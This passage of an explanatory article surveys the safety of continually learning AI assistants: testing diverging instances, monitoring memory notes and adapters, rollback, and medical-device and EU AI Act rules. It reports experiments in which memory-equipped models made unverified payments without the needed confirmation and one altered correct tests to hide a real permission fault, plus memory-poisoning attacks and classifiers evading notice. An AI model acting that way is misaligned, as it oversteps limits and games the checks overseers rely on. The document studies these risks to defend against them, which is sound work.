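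One of Chan's suggestions, metamorphic testing, takes less work. It checks that an answer stays the same when something irrelevant changes, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct answer. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws in the same way by day and by night, even after the laws have changed. To check the effect of memory, a tester could ask two users' instances the same question about compound interest and flag any difference in substance. Chan notes that researchers haven't yet tried such methods on systems that keep learning, and doesn't expect them to be enough on their own.

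*Hair-Trigger Alignment* argues, with a proof and experiments, that even more thorough testing of a model's visible responses before release cannot reliably determine whether it will stay aligned after an update. Two models can give the same answers while having different weights, and the same update may then change them differently.

The filters around a model can also go out of date. Some providers train safety classifiers on a model's internal representations of text. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues shifted these representations by about one degree. The chance that a classifier would rate a harmful example above a harmless one fell from 85% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. Its average confidence fell by only 14%, and it made 72% of its mistakes with high confidence, so an operator monitoring confidence would have noticed little. If learning shifted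 an instance's representations by a similar amount, the user could lose the protection of both the filter and the original tests.

Barez hopes that researchers can eventually examine a model's internal mechanisms instead of its answers. If they knew which 50 internal features produced refusals, they could check those 50 after every update and might see a weakness before it affected behaviour. Existing methods for finding these features assume the model doesn't change, and nobody has reliable tools for tracking them as a model learns.

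### Why months of memory are hard to simulate

A tester could instead simulate an old instance by writing the notes that six months of use would have produced. In the Redwood Research essay, Mallen doubts this would work even if the tester had the resources to build a memory store of realistic size.

Real notes are hard to imitate because of how they accumulate. An assistant writes a note in March that affects its advice in April. The advice affects what the user does and asks next, and the assistant records that in May. At each step, some notes get used and kept while others get overwritten or ignored. A tester who generates 500 plausible notes in an afternoon can match the number and subjects of the notes that remain after months of use, but skips the process that selected them. If the dangerous notes are the ones most likely to survive that process, the artificial store will probably not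 contain them.

The argument is strongest for memory stores that many instances share, which is the case Mallen has in mind. A private list of a few dozen facts about one person has a shorter history and is easier to imitate. Cahyono found that one added line was enough to cause harmful effects.

*MemArena* (2026) tests personal-memory assistants on simulated histories that cover many days. Its list of invalid uses includes certifying that a system protects real users' privacy, because the data are synthetic and in English only, and the 144 privacy questions reflect a single idea of what should stay private.

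*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes three options for a company. It could build the synthetic stores anyway, which makes every audit more expensive. It could test real instances at intervals during deployment, which is also expensive, and Mallen adds that the audit team may by then be busy with the next model. Or it could test the model without any history and hope that the results carry over. The article is cautiously optimistic about the last option if the learning takes the form of text and can move the system only a limited distance from the tested version. It is much less optimistic when the learning changes the weights in ways nobody can read.

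### What a sample of instances can show

Testing real instances avoids the simulation problem, but a provider with a million of them can test only some. Suppose it picks 300 at random, tests each one and finds no failures. If a share p of all the instances were faulty, the probability of picking 300 sound ones would be

(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

If 1% of the instances were faulty, the chance of 300 tests without a failure would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049, and a larger faulty share would make it lower. The provider can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the instances are faulty. As a rule of thumb, n tests without a failure give an upper limit of about 3/n on the faulty share.

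A perfect result on 300 instances is compatible with nearly 1% of all instances being faulty, which would affect nearly 10,000 people out of a million. Identical frozen copies don't need to be sampled this way.

Larger samples lower the limit slowly. To bring it down to 100 faulty instances in a million, the provider would have to test about 30,000. If only one instance in the million were faulty, the provider would have to test 950,000 to have a 95% chance of including it. Williams and colleagues note the same difficulty with conversations, where a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

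The calculation also assumes that each test always detects a fault. If a test catches a faulty instance only 30% of the time, 300 clean results limit the faulty share to about 3.3%, or 33,000 instances. The calculation assumes a random sample too, but users who let a company study their conversations may differ from those who refuse. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who allow their data to improve OpenAI's models, and left out business customers.

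A provider can test more of the instances it expects to have faults, such as those with many notes about loneliness or illness, and then weight the results so that they represent all users. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling for rare failures. It works only if the provider has guessed correctly where the faults are.

Even a large sample describes only the day of the test. Suppose that at most 1% of instances are faulty today and that 0.5% of the sound ones become faulty each month. After six months, the limit is

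1 − 0.99 × 0.995⁶ ≈ 3.9%,

or about 39,000 in a million. The 0.5% is an invented figure, and the provider couldn't get the real one from a single round of testing. It would have to test the same 300 instances again a month later. If all were still sound, the monthly rate would be below about 1% with 95% confidence, and a rate of 1% a month adds up to about 11% in a year. Two clean rounds of 300 tests would thus leave room for more than 100,000 faulty instances by the following year.

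This arithmetic assumes faults appear one at a time. If copies share a memory store or receive the same update, thousands of faults could appear on the same day, and last month's sample would give no warning of them.

### Testing the path

Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that no one can retest every instance after every change. They propose studying how a system changes in general and using this knowledge to predict how particular instances will change.

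The first half happens in a "trajectory elicitation sandbox", a controlled environment where many copies of a system go through long series of sessions in parallel. Evaluators can write the inputs, including hostile ones, have simulated users respond to the system, or let the system choose its next task. After each exchange, the copy receives feedback and learns from it, just as it would in a product. At regular intervals, the evaluators run ordinary tests of capabilities and of tendencies such as refusal. They pause learning during these tests so that the copy doesn't learn from them.

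Each copy then has a series of profiles, for example from sessions 0, 50 and 100. From many such series, evaluators can estimate how likely ordinary use is to make the system unsafe and how much effort an attacker would need to make it unsafe.

The other half is a monitor that makes predictions about instances in real use. Each sandbox run supplies training examples that pair an instance's state and the inputs that followed with the profile that testers later measured. A monitor trained on these examples could estimate, for example, the chance that a user's current instance will refuse less often after 20 more sessions. It should also attach an uncertainty estimate to each prediction, and flag instances that are becoming harder to predict or whose inputs look like an attack. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite one existing example, a statistical model by Bigelow and others that predicts how a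 language model's behaviour shifts as evidence builds up within a single conversation.

Parts of the sandbox already exist. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026) tests assistants over a series of sessions with a simulated user, and carries both the memory store and the state of the assistant's applications from each session to the next. If the assistant deletes a file by mistake, the file is still missing in later sessions, and any resulting failure counts against the assistant. The test measures how well memory works, not whether the assistant stays safe, but evaluators could add safety tests at intervals.

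Pacchiardi and colleagues raise two fundamental obstacles to their own proposal. One is that small differences may grow. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, the gap between two nearly identical starting states grows roughly as

gap after t steps ≈ δ₀ × e^(λt),

where δ₀ is the initial gap and λ, called the Lyapunov exponent, is positive. More careful measurement buys little extra warning. If the gap doubles every week, measuring the starting state ten times more precisely extends a useful forecast by only about 3.3 weeks. If instances behave like this, two users whose notes differ by one sentence could end up with very different assistants, and a monitor trained in the sandbox would soon fail in real use.

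The other obstacle is that a system may have several stable end states, or attractors, and a copy that starts near one moves toward it. An assistant that records its user's preference for agreement may agree more, receive more approval and record the preference more firmly, until it always agrees. Another copy might settle into being frank. If every copy in the sandbox happens to start near the frank state, the evaluators will never see one that always agrees. Attackers make both obstacles worse, because they can search for inputs that push an instance into a state the evaluators missed.

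One pair of diverging paths proves that small differences can grow, and one path to a bad end state proves that such a state exists. But no number of well-behaved paths can rule out either outcome in a state nobody tried.

Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that whether a given system has these problems, and how badly, is an empirical question. They want evaluators to start testing today's memory features in sandboxes, where mistakes still do fairly little harm, and developers to use the results to choose more predictable ways of learning. They accept that the objection that no general-purpose learning system could avoid both obstacles may be true, but say that only such experiments could show it.

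Their suggestions include learning that stops before it goes beyond the reach of reliable prediction, mechanisms that pause or undo learning when a monitor raises an alarm, and contractive update rules. A rule is contractive if, whenever two instances receive the same input, the gap between their states shrinks by at least a fixed factor c < 1:

gap after the update ≤ c × gap before.

If c = 0.9, 50 sessions of identical input would shrink an initial difference to about 0.5% of its original size. Such a rule deals with both obstacles, because small gaps can't grow and any fixed pattern of input leads to only one end state. Real users supply different inputs, so instances would still diverge. If these inputs add at most d to the gap in each session, the long-run gap can't exceed d/(1 − c), which is 10d when c = 0.9.

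A rule that shrinks old differences between instances also makes each instance gradually forget what it learned about its user long ago. A user who mentioned a penicillin allergy once, 50 sessions ago, would not want that memory to fade to 0.5% of its original strength. Developers might therefore exempt some facts from the rule, and the guarantee wouldn't cover those.

The proposal is a position paper without experiments, and Pacchiardi and colleagues admit that developers would adopt its recommendations voluntarily. Its most useful feature may be that evaluators can try it now on ordinary chatbot memory and find out within months whether the paths are predictable. If they are not, it would be useful to know that before anyone sells assistants whose weights change every day.

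### Naming an instance

Whichever instances the testers choose, their results need a label that identifies what they tested. Programmers label software with hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash. Replicate, a company that hosts models, already identifies each deployed model by its hash, so a tester who records the hash can check later that the files being served are identical to the tested ones. Abraham and Bucknall found no other provider or host that offers this, and they cite Replicate as proof that it is technically feasible.

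A hash of the base model's weights would not be enough to identify an assistant that has diverged. A full identifier would need to include the base version, the adapter (or a mark that there isn't one), the memory store on a given date, and the version of the system prompt and filters, which Ristea and Mavroudis count as part of the configuration. A company could print the versions of the base model, system prompt and filters in its system card and show the full identifier in each user's settings. Users would then see that the published tests covered the parts listed in the system card, and that nobody has tested their adapter or memory store.

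The user would still have to trust the provider's word. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a stronger method, attestation, in which the model runs in a protected area of a processor that signs each answer together with a record of the software it loaded. Outsiders can check the signature without seeing the weights, so they could detect a change even if the provider tried to hide it, as long as the provider had set up the hardware honestly. Attestation needs the provider's cooperation and equipment that doesn't yet exist for AI on a commercial scale. Memory would complicate it because the record would have to be renewed every time a note changed.

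Outsiders can also send a model a fixed set of questions and compare the answers over time, without the provider's cooperation. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest keeping some questions secret, so that a provider can't prepare for them. But an outsider can't question someone else's instance, and notes stored in the outsider's own account would alter the answers. With memory off, the method identifies the served system but gives no information about any user's copy.

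Someone could work out a short note from its memory hash by computing the hashes of likely sentences, so the company would have to mix in a secret number for each user. To reconstruct an instance after something has gone wrong, the company would have to keep old copies of the notes, including ones the user has deleted. A hash also can't show how much the notes have changed. Correcting a comma and adding "Prefers short, simple answers" both produce a new hash, but only the second is likely to make the assistant leave out a safety warning. If someone talks to an assistant every day, its notes might change several hundred times in a year, and testers will have examined almost none of those versions.

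## Monitoring and correcting many different instances

A provider that can't test every version of every assistant can still monitor the assistants in use and step in when one goes wrong. How much it can see depends on where an instance stores what it has learned. A person can read text notes but not an adapter, so for an adapter the provider can compare the adapted model with its base model. With a million instances, it may have to rely on statistics.

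### Reading the notes

Text is the easiest form of memory to supervise. *Continual Learning in Token Space*, an article from the agent-memory company Letta, explains that developers can save dated copies of it, compare versions, delete entries, or go back to an earlier copy. If a user's notes have grown from 45 lines to 50 since last month, a reviewer needs to read only the five new ones. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* adds that a filter can check the notes directly. A filter applied only to conversations would have to predict what the system will learn from them.

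The hard part of monitoring is predicting how a note will affect a model's later behavior. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude models did minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When a model asked for confirmation, a scripted user told it to stop asking, and the model wrote itself a note. The model then faced simulated high-stakes tasks, such as making a large payment to an unverified account. With its notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted without the necessary check in 66% to 81% of runs, and Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%. Without memory, each did so in fewer than 1%.

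The researchers rated instructions and notes on a five-step scale, from permission for one action on one occasion to general permission for irreversible actions that affect other people. Of 599 notes, 93% gave broader permission than the user's instruction, by about two steps on average.

Flagging broad notes is not a reliable safeguard, because the ratings did not consistently predict how often a model acted unsafely. Even when the two models received the transcript of the chore instead of a note, they acted unsafely in 10% to 60% of runs. The transcript contained only what the user had said, so the models must have interpreted the permission too broadly when they used it.

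A harmful note can also look like sensible advice. In another experiment, agents correctly updated outdated software tests and often noted that when a test disagrees with the code, the test needs updating. A filter for malicious content would not have caught these notes. The agents later met correct tests that had caught a real fault, such as a permission check that gave unknown users an administrator's rights. In 82% of runs with its notes, Claude Sonnet 5 altered the test so that it no longer caught the fault, compared with 3% of runs without memory.

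Some changes to notes have no effect. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) warns that a changed memory store does not prove a lasting change in behaviour. A log of edits can therefore overstate or understate how much an instance has changed.

The most direct way to find out what a note does is to remove it. Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, built this check into a memory system. When the system cites a note as a reason for its answer, it writes the answer again without the note, and a scoring model rates both:

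influence of a note = score with the note − score without it.

If removing the note leaves the answer unchanged, the system stops citing it. The score measures how useful a note is to the user, but an overseer could likewise run the payment task with and without the note about confirmation. For a user with 50 notes, removing each in turn and running 100 tasks each time takes 5,000 answers. Some notes may do harm only in combination, so the overseer may also need to test pairs, and 50 notes form 1,225 of them.

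*Remembering More, Risking More* proposes a check that takes less work and runs when the system uses its memory. Memory can cause a violation only if the system retrieves a harmful item, so a monitor can examine the request and the retrieved notes before the model writes anything. If the monitor predicts a violation, the system can drop the suspect notes, answer without memory, or send the case for review.

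Other checks apply before an agent saves a note. *When Not to Write Memory* (2026) describes GovMem, which requires an agent to support a lesson with evidence, look for counterevidence and state where the lesson applies. Repetition alone doesn't count as evidence, because an agent that has read one faulty log five times has made only one observation. GovMem admitted fewer false lessons in the paper's internal tests, but automatic approval was brittle when outside reviewers judged the results.

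### A change of mind or tampering

Some of an assistant's notes about its user are wrong because somebody planted them. Suppose an assistant has recorded that its user likes detailed technical explanations, and six weeks later it reads a sentence asking for short summaries with no code. The user may have moved into management, want brevity only in meetings, or be joking. An attacker could also have hidden the sentence in a document the assistant read.

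Existing systems tend to use a simple rule, such as believing the latest statement or believing only what the user types. Hossain and colleagues prove that no rule that looks only at timing and source can do well against an attacker who can imitate both:

attacks accepted + genuine changes rejected ≥ 1 − δ.

A rule that judges changes by their timing and source can make two kinds of error: accepting an attack or rejecting a genuine change. The two error rates add up to at least 1 − δ, where δ measures how far the timing and source of the best imitation differ from those of genuine changes, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap). If an attacker can get δ down to 0.2, the error rates add up to at least 80%, so a rule that accepts 20% of the attacks must reject at least 60% of the genuine changes.

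CAPTURE avoids this limit by using the whole history and asking questions. A small model extracts the claim from each message or document, along with the claim's scope and how long it is likely to last. Another component then decides whether to keep the old note, add a new one, limit the old one to certain situations, replace it, quarantine the claim or ask the user. It asks when its uncertainty about the right action passes a threshold, which the researchers set to allow at most one question in 12 interactions.

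Confidence in a note fades at a rate that depends on the note's type. The base rates are 1% a day for stable values, 10% for preferences tied to a project and 50% for passing goals, giving half-lives of about 69 days, 7 days and 1.4 days. A quarantined claim can't influence answers, and the system deletes it after about two weeks unless something corroborates it.

The researchers tested CAPTURE on 480 invented episodes with 96 simulated users, using two open models with 8 billion parameters. The second column gives results against an attacker who has CAPTURE's published weights and tries 32 rewordings of each attack.

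| Method | Attacks that succeed | Same, with an adaptive attacker | Genuine changes followed | Jokes, typos and weak hints wrongly stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believe the latest statement | 51.6% | not tested | 85.7% | 41.2% |
| Believe only the user's own channel | 20.0% | 22.1% | 74.1% | 19.6% |
| Simpler model with the same training labels | 15.9% | 27.9% | 82.1% | 12.4% |
| CAPTURE | 11.5% | 24.7% | 83.5% | 8.9% |

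The simpler model achieves most of the improvement, so much of it comes from the training labels. Against the adaptive attacker, the difference between CAPTURE and the rule that trusts only the user's channel is not statistically significant, though CAPTURE follows more genuine changes. When users paste planted text into the chat themselves, the channel rule lets in 43.6% of the attacks, compared with 17.5% for CAPTURE.

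Twelve outside testers wrote another 240 attacks, and 18.3% of them got past CAPTURE. The researchers also replayed the histories of 40 real people who had used an assistant for two to three weeks. CAPTURE kept most of its advantage in answer quality in that test, but the researchers had written the attacks themselves. The system adds about 0.63 seconds to each turn. It can't help with the notes that Liang and colleagues studied, because those users really had told the assistant to stop asking.

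### Comparing changed weights with the base model

CAPTURE works only on text. When learning has changed the weights, an overseer can run the same passage through the instance and its base model and subtract one set of activations (the values a model computes internally as it reads) from the other. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that this difference shows clear signs of the training when the finetuning was narrow, which is encouraging for adapters that a company trains on one kind of document. The traces may be fainter in an assistant that learns a little from a year of mixed conversations.

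A persona vector lets the overseer look for a particular trait. Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains it. It starts from a plain description of a trait, such as flattery, and produces two groups of activations, one in which the model shows the trait and one in which it doesn't. The vector is the difference between the two averages:

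v = mean(activations with the trait) − mean(activations without it).

To check an instance, an overseer can give it and the base model the same questions and compute

shift = (h_instance − h_base) · v / ‖v‖,

where h is the average activation on those questions. A positive result means that the instance has moved towards flattery. The result is one number per trait, so a provider can store it for every instance and watch it over time. Subtracting a multiple of v from the activations while the model runs can suppress the trait without retraining.

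The method finds only traits that someone has described. The vector may also become inaccurate as the weights change. Sahoo and colleagues found a similar problem when a small shift in a model's representations caused safety classifiers to fail.

Signals from the training process are easier to collect but less reliable. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) tracked the direction of adapters and the size of their updates while narrow training made models misaligned, looking for a jump that would mark the change. The signals sometimes moved, but not reliably when the behaviour changed. The internal representations swung back and forth throughout training, whether the model was getting better or worse, so an alarm based on them would often be wrong.

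*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* reports that after fine-tuning that caused broad misalignment, models could recognise their own output only about as well as chance. A provider could therefore include a short recognition test in its regular checks, but a poor score would not show what else had changed.

### Statistics across the population

Reading everyone's conversations is impractical, and privacy law limits it. A provider can instead automatically compute a few figures for each instance, such as how often it refuses, how long its answers are and how often it takes irreversible actions without asking. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend tracking such broad indicators, much as drug regulators collect reports of side effects after approving a medicine.

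Suppose instances refuse 2% of requests on average, and one has handled 500 requests without a refusal. The probability of this happening by chance is 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. For a single instance, that would be strong evidence of a fault, but among a million healthy instances, about 41 would refuse nothing by chance. Many more would refuse nothing because their users rarely ask for anything an assistant would refuse, such as users who ask only about recipes.

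The model can answer a sample of the user's requests twice, once with the instance's memory and adapter and once without them. Because the requests are the same, any systematic difference between the answers comes from the instance's state, not from the user's interests. An automatic judge can compare the answers. This method doubles the computing for the sampled requests.

When faults are rare, most alarms can be false. If 100 instances in a million are faulty, a monitor that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest raises 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. Reviewers would have to examine about 112 flagged instances for each fault they found.

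Cursor has used this kind of monitoring successfully. Jackson and colleagues found the flaw in Composer's reward through a falling share of edits, and the fault showed up in the average because everybody uses one model. If instances were trained separately, the average could stay level while a few of them got much worse. A search for outliers would find those few but miss a drift that all instances share, so a provider also needs to compare the instances with the released version.

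### Pausing and going back

When monitoring flags an instance, the mildest response is to stop it from learning while letting the user keep using it. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest this among other safeguards.

With text notes, the overseer can delete a single entry and leave the rest. The deletion may not last, because a product that also draws on past chats could write the same note again. The deleted note may also have led to others. An agent that skipped confirmation for a month because of it may have recorded that its user is happy with fast work, and that second note would remain.

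A provider can correct an instance's weights by restoring an earlier adapter, but the instance then loses everything it has learned since. Storing weekly copies of the 34-megabyte adapters described earlier for a million customers would take about 1.8 petabytes for a year's worth. If the fault persists once it appears, the provider can find the last good version with a binary search, testing the middle copy, discarding the half that can't contain the point where the fault appeared, and repeating. For 52 weekly copies, this takes about six rounds.

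Restoring an instance to an earlier version doesn't change its user, and someone who wore down an assistant's refusals over six months will probably do it again. It also doesn't undo the instance's past actions or delete any notes it wrote where other instances can read them.

### Limiting how far an instance can drift

A provider can also set limits in advance. *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) describes a gate for changes to an agent's harness, the software around the model that holds its memory and tools. The system proposes several revisions and tests them without touching the version in use. It measures improvement on the current task as

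Δ = P(new version) − P(current version),

where P is performance on a set of test cases. It also checks that the agent can still do what it did reliably before, on a separate set of cases that the agent never learns from, and that its output remains usable. If no revision passes, that part stays as it was.

A strict gate can block useful learning without this showing up in safety figures. *When Validation Stops Learning* (2026), which concerns robots that learn from demonstrations and corrections, points out that if a gate rejects every update, no harmful updates get through but the robot learns nothing. The paper recommends that evaluators count the useful updates a gate rejected as well as the harmful ones it accepted.

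When copies learn through changes to their weights, one simple limit is to stop training early. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) fine-tuned models to write insecure code and saved copies at intervals over 40 training steps. In the seven runs that produced broad misalignment, the last safe copy had learned, on average, 93% of the coding skill. But that copy came anywhere from step 8 to step 36. Two runs of Qwen3-235B that differed only in their random seed stayed safe until steps 24 and 12, respectively. A provider therefore could not choose one stopping point for all its customers and would have to test each run during training.

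Another approach restricts what training can change inside the model. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalises changes to internal features that carry misalignment. The penalty worked for one pass through the training data, but with longer training the misalignment gradually returned, probably because the model had developed another route to it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a more durable result from blocking a direction the model already had before fine-tuning. After two passes, 0.024% of answers were misaligned, compared with 25.3% without the block. Two passes is still a short period of training compared with years of daily weight updates in an assistant.

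A limit also needs a measure of distance, and experiments by Alssum and colleagues suggested that distance between weights is a poor one. A limit on behaviour is closer to what matters. If the released model recommended product P 70% of the time and an instance now recommends it 90% of the time, the instance has moved 20 percentage points on that question. A provider could allow large movements on questions about shopping and almost none on requests for help with weapons. The limit would cover only the questions on the provider's list.

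### Repeated character training

A provider could also accept that instances will drift and keep correcting them. Character training teaches a model the personality and values its developer wants. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes a hypothetical service in which a model that learns from use gets a small amount of character training every day before it goes back to users. The article compares this to the Cursor process that Jackson and colleagues describe, which is also daily but does not include character training.

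Evidence on whether this would work is mixed. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes GPT-4o models that became misaligned after training on insecure code and were then trained on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. Afterwards they gave misaligned answers to standard questions about 0.1% of the time. But when the system prompt resembled the original coding data, they still occasionally gave such answers to two of the eight questions. A provider that ran only the standard test after each day's training would conclude that the correction had worked.

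*An Emergent Mirage* found that a few good examples appeared to cure misalignment almost at once. The apparent cure depended on superficial features of the training texts. When the researchers made those features uniform, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. A daily schedule might produce the same cycles, with users meeting the model at a different point in the cycle each day.

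Training the model before its copies start to drift may be more promising. Of the methods tested in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, only fine-tuning models to recognise their own output consistently reduced later misalignment without making any individual measure worse. A provider could do this once, to the base model. But *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that by mid-2026 there was little public research on character training, and the main trade-offs of such training were unknown.

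### Why one repair no longer reaches everyone

When every copy is identical, a provider that finds a fault can correct the weights, test the result and replace the model everywhere. Once copies differ, the provider can still change some things for everyone at once, such as the system prompt and the filters on inputs and outputs. But these act alongside each user's notes and adapter, so a change may work for one user and not for another.

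Suppose the provider adds a safety correction F to the base weights W. A customer with an adapter BA then has

W + F + BA.

The provider has tested W + F, but the customer's own training may have weakened the refusals that F restores. In the experiments by Alssum and colleagues, adapters trained on harmless maths problems undid much of a model's safety training, and they might undo a repair as well. The provider can be sure the repair works only by testing it with each adapter.

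The number of answers needed for testing is

instances × questions × repeats × rounds.

Testing a frozen model on 2,000 questions, each asked ten times, takes 20,000 answers per release. If a million instances take the same test every month, that takes 240 billion answers a year. At a hundredth of a cent per answer, testing the frozen model costs 2 dollars per release, while testing the instances costs 24 million dollars a year. If each question is instead an agent task that costs ten cents per run, testing the instances costs 24 billion dollars a year.

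Providers can save money by running a cheap check on every instance, such as a persona-vector reading, and fully testing only those that look suspicious. This works as long as the check detects the dangerous faults.

### When the base model is replaced

Providers replace their models every few months. Notes carry over easily, and *Continual Learning in Token Space* counts it as an advantage that text can move to a new model, even another company's. But the same note can affect the new model differently. In Cahyono's experiment, the line about preferring short answers did far more harm with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite than with GPT-6 Luna. A user whose notes haven't changed for a year may therefore get a noticeably different assistant when the model changes, and the provider would have to retest any notes it had tested with the old model.

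Adapters generally don't work on a new base model. If the new model's matrices have a different size, the provider can't add the old adapter's correction to them. If they have the same size but come from a new training run, the correction would be close to noise, for the same reason that adapters from different base models can't be merged. The provider has to train a new adapter on the customer's original data, and it won't match the old one exactly because the base model and the random choices in training are different. Persona vectors and other monitors that rely on a model's internal values also have to be recomputed.

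Discarding an old adapter has some benefit for an overseer, because it removes whatever faults had accumulated in it, including ones nobody found. A provider could use each new release as a scheduled reset, but customers would have to teach their assistants again.

### Legible and bounded learning

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* sorts learning systems by two properties that determine how well these methods work. An update is legible if a person can read it, like a text note, and bounded if it can move an instance only a limited distance from the tested version. Both are matters of degree. According to the article, every risk it discusses is much more severe when updates are neither legible nor bounded, because an overseer then can't read what an instance has learned, easily notice a fault spreading between instances, or simply delete the memories of an instance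 that has drifted too far.

That comparison seems right, since many of the tools for notes have no equivalent for weights. But legible notes can mislead a reader, as experiments by Liang and colleagues show, and a line of text can change behaviour a great deal. Once somebody suspects a cause, it is easier to find and remove in text than in weights.

The main objection is that safer ways of learning may make models less capable. Steven Byrnes argues that if language models can make open-ended discoveries, such as inventing a new field and then building others on top of it, they will need to keep changing their weights, because notes in a context window can't hold centuries' worth of unfamiliar and interconnected ideas. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* accepts that the hardest research may require unbounded updates, but finds it plausible that legible notes will be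 enough for most office work.

If so, companies might keep their freely learning systems for internal use and a few trusted partners, and give the public frequent snapshots, each tested before release. Public users would again share the same weights, and overseers would only have to watch the notes. According to the article, competition could undermine this arrangement. Developers of open models will probably release systems with unbounded updates anyway, and if those turn out to be much more useful, other companies will be under pressure to sell them too.

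## Who answers for a changed instance under the law

Medical device regulators had to think about diverging copies before chatbots had memory. A locked device keeps the parameters its maker fixed before sale, while an adaptive device keeps learning from the patients it is used on. A regulator may therefore approve an adaptive device once, but its copies can become slightly different in each hospital.

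### One device in many hospitals

In *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, Hatherley and Sparrow (2023) argue that earlier writers concentrated on the "update problem", which is whether regulators should approve only the version they examined or also later versions. This problem concerns change over time, called diachronic evolution or drift. They think earlier writers neglected differences between copies, called synchronic variation or divergence. Hospitals differ in their patients, procedures and record-keeping, so copies that learn locally will eventually give different answers about the same patient.

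A regulator would then have to monitor every copy. The more copies there are, the more likely it is that one fails badly enough to discredit the rest. If each copy had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of such a failure in a year, 500 hospitals with one copy each would have a 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39% chance of at least one failure.

A patient who has robotic surgery at two hospitals may face different risks from the same product at each, and the manufacturer may be unable to tell either surgeon what those risks are. Hatherley and Sparrow doubt that standard product information is enough for informed consent in such cases. Some copies may also stop improving while others get better, leaving some hospitals with a worse device under the same name.

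Federated learning can remove the differences between copies. Each hospital trains on its own data, sends back only the result, and receives a model that combines the results from all of them. But many hospitals can't afford the computing equipment, and an implant would need a data link that hackers could attack. A single shared model may also be mediocre everywhere, or work best for the largest group of patients. Hatherley and Sparrow conclude that the choice will sometimes be between letting copies diverge and not using adaptive devices.

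They offer no measurements, and when they wrote, regulators had approved only locked systems. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) cites a finding that only 2% of AI devices approved in the United States had reported an update with new data. Regulators have therefore had few diverging devices to learn from.

### Change control plans

Regulators have been moving from approving a medical device once towards supervising it for its whole life. *Continual Learning in Medical Devices* (Vokinger, Feuerriegel and Kesselheim, 2021) discusses this shift. The US Food and Drug Administration lets a maker get approval for future changes together with the device. Congress wrote this arrangement, the predetermined change control plan, into law in December 2022.

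The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes a plan with three parts. The device maker lists the specific changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If it follows the plan, it can make the changes without a new application. A significant change that falls outside the plan or skips the planned tests will probably need a new application. The FDA issued a further final version in August 2025, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) report in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

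The maker also has to state whether software will make the changes automatically and whether all devices will change in the same way. If devices will change differently, the plan should describe the local conditions that justify the difference. Suppose a company sells software that warns nurses about sepsis. Its plan could let each hospital's copy retrain every three months on that hospital's patient data, provided the new version catches at least 85% of known cases in a separate test set. If it doesn't, the hospital keeps the old version.

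An adapter that a company trains for one hospital fits this scheme well, since it is a local change that the company can test before release. The FDA also recommends that test data usually come from several sites other than those that supplied the training data. This suits the adapter less well, because it may do worse at other hospitals by design.

A memory profile is harder to classify under the FDA's guidance, which covers modifications to the AI model. A stored note that a doctor wants shorter summaries doesn't change the model, and it could count as a local change to the device or simply as input. The FDA prefers a small number of specific changes that a maker can test, but a maker can't list in advance every note that thousands of doctors will prompt. The maker could instead limit automatic changes, as the FDA suggests, for example with a rule that no note may suppress a safety warning.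 The question usually doesn't arise for an ordinary chatbot, because its maker doesn't sell it for diagnosis or treatment.

A plan also can't replace monitoring. The FDA acknowledged in 2025 that tests on past data and fixed benchmarks are not designed to predict how a device will behave in use, according to Medical Device Network's *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring* (2025). It asked the industry how to measure that behavior.

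### Substantial modification in the EU

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties on high-risk systems. These include systems for recruitment, education and law enforcement, as well as safety components of products such as machinery. The provider, usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, must carry out or obtain a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, data and human oversight. An organisation that uses the system at work is a deployer and has lighter duties.

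Under Article 3(23), a change after release is a substantial modification if the initial assessment did not foresee or plan it and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. A substantially modified system is legally new and needs another assessment.

Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them and put them in the technical documentation. Recital 128, an explanatory passage that the 2026 amendments did not change, describes such learning as automatically adapting how the system carries out its functions. Article 15 adds a duty to deal with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become its later inputs.

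This closely resembles the FDA's approach, except that the FDA asks makers to declare whether devices will differ from one another, while the EU definition compares a system only with its own assessed state. The EU definition covers a system's drift from that state, but whoever applies it must decide how to treat divergence between copies.

In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, describes a retailer whose system ranks job applicants. If the retailer also uses the system to judge existing staff for promotion and adds video analysis, that is probably a substantial modification. Retraining it on the latest year of applications, or changing the scoring weights through the vendor's settings page, might not count as one, even though either could shift results between groups of applicants.

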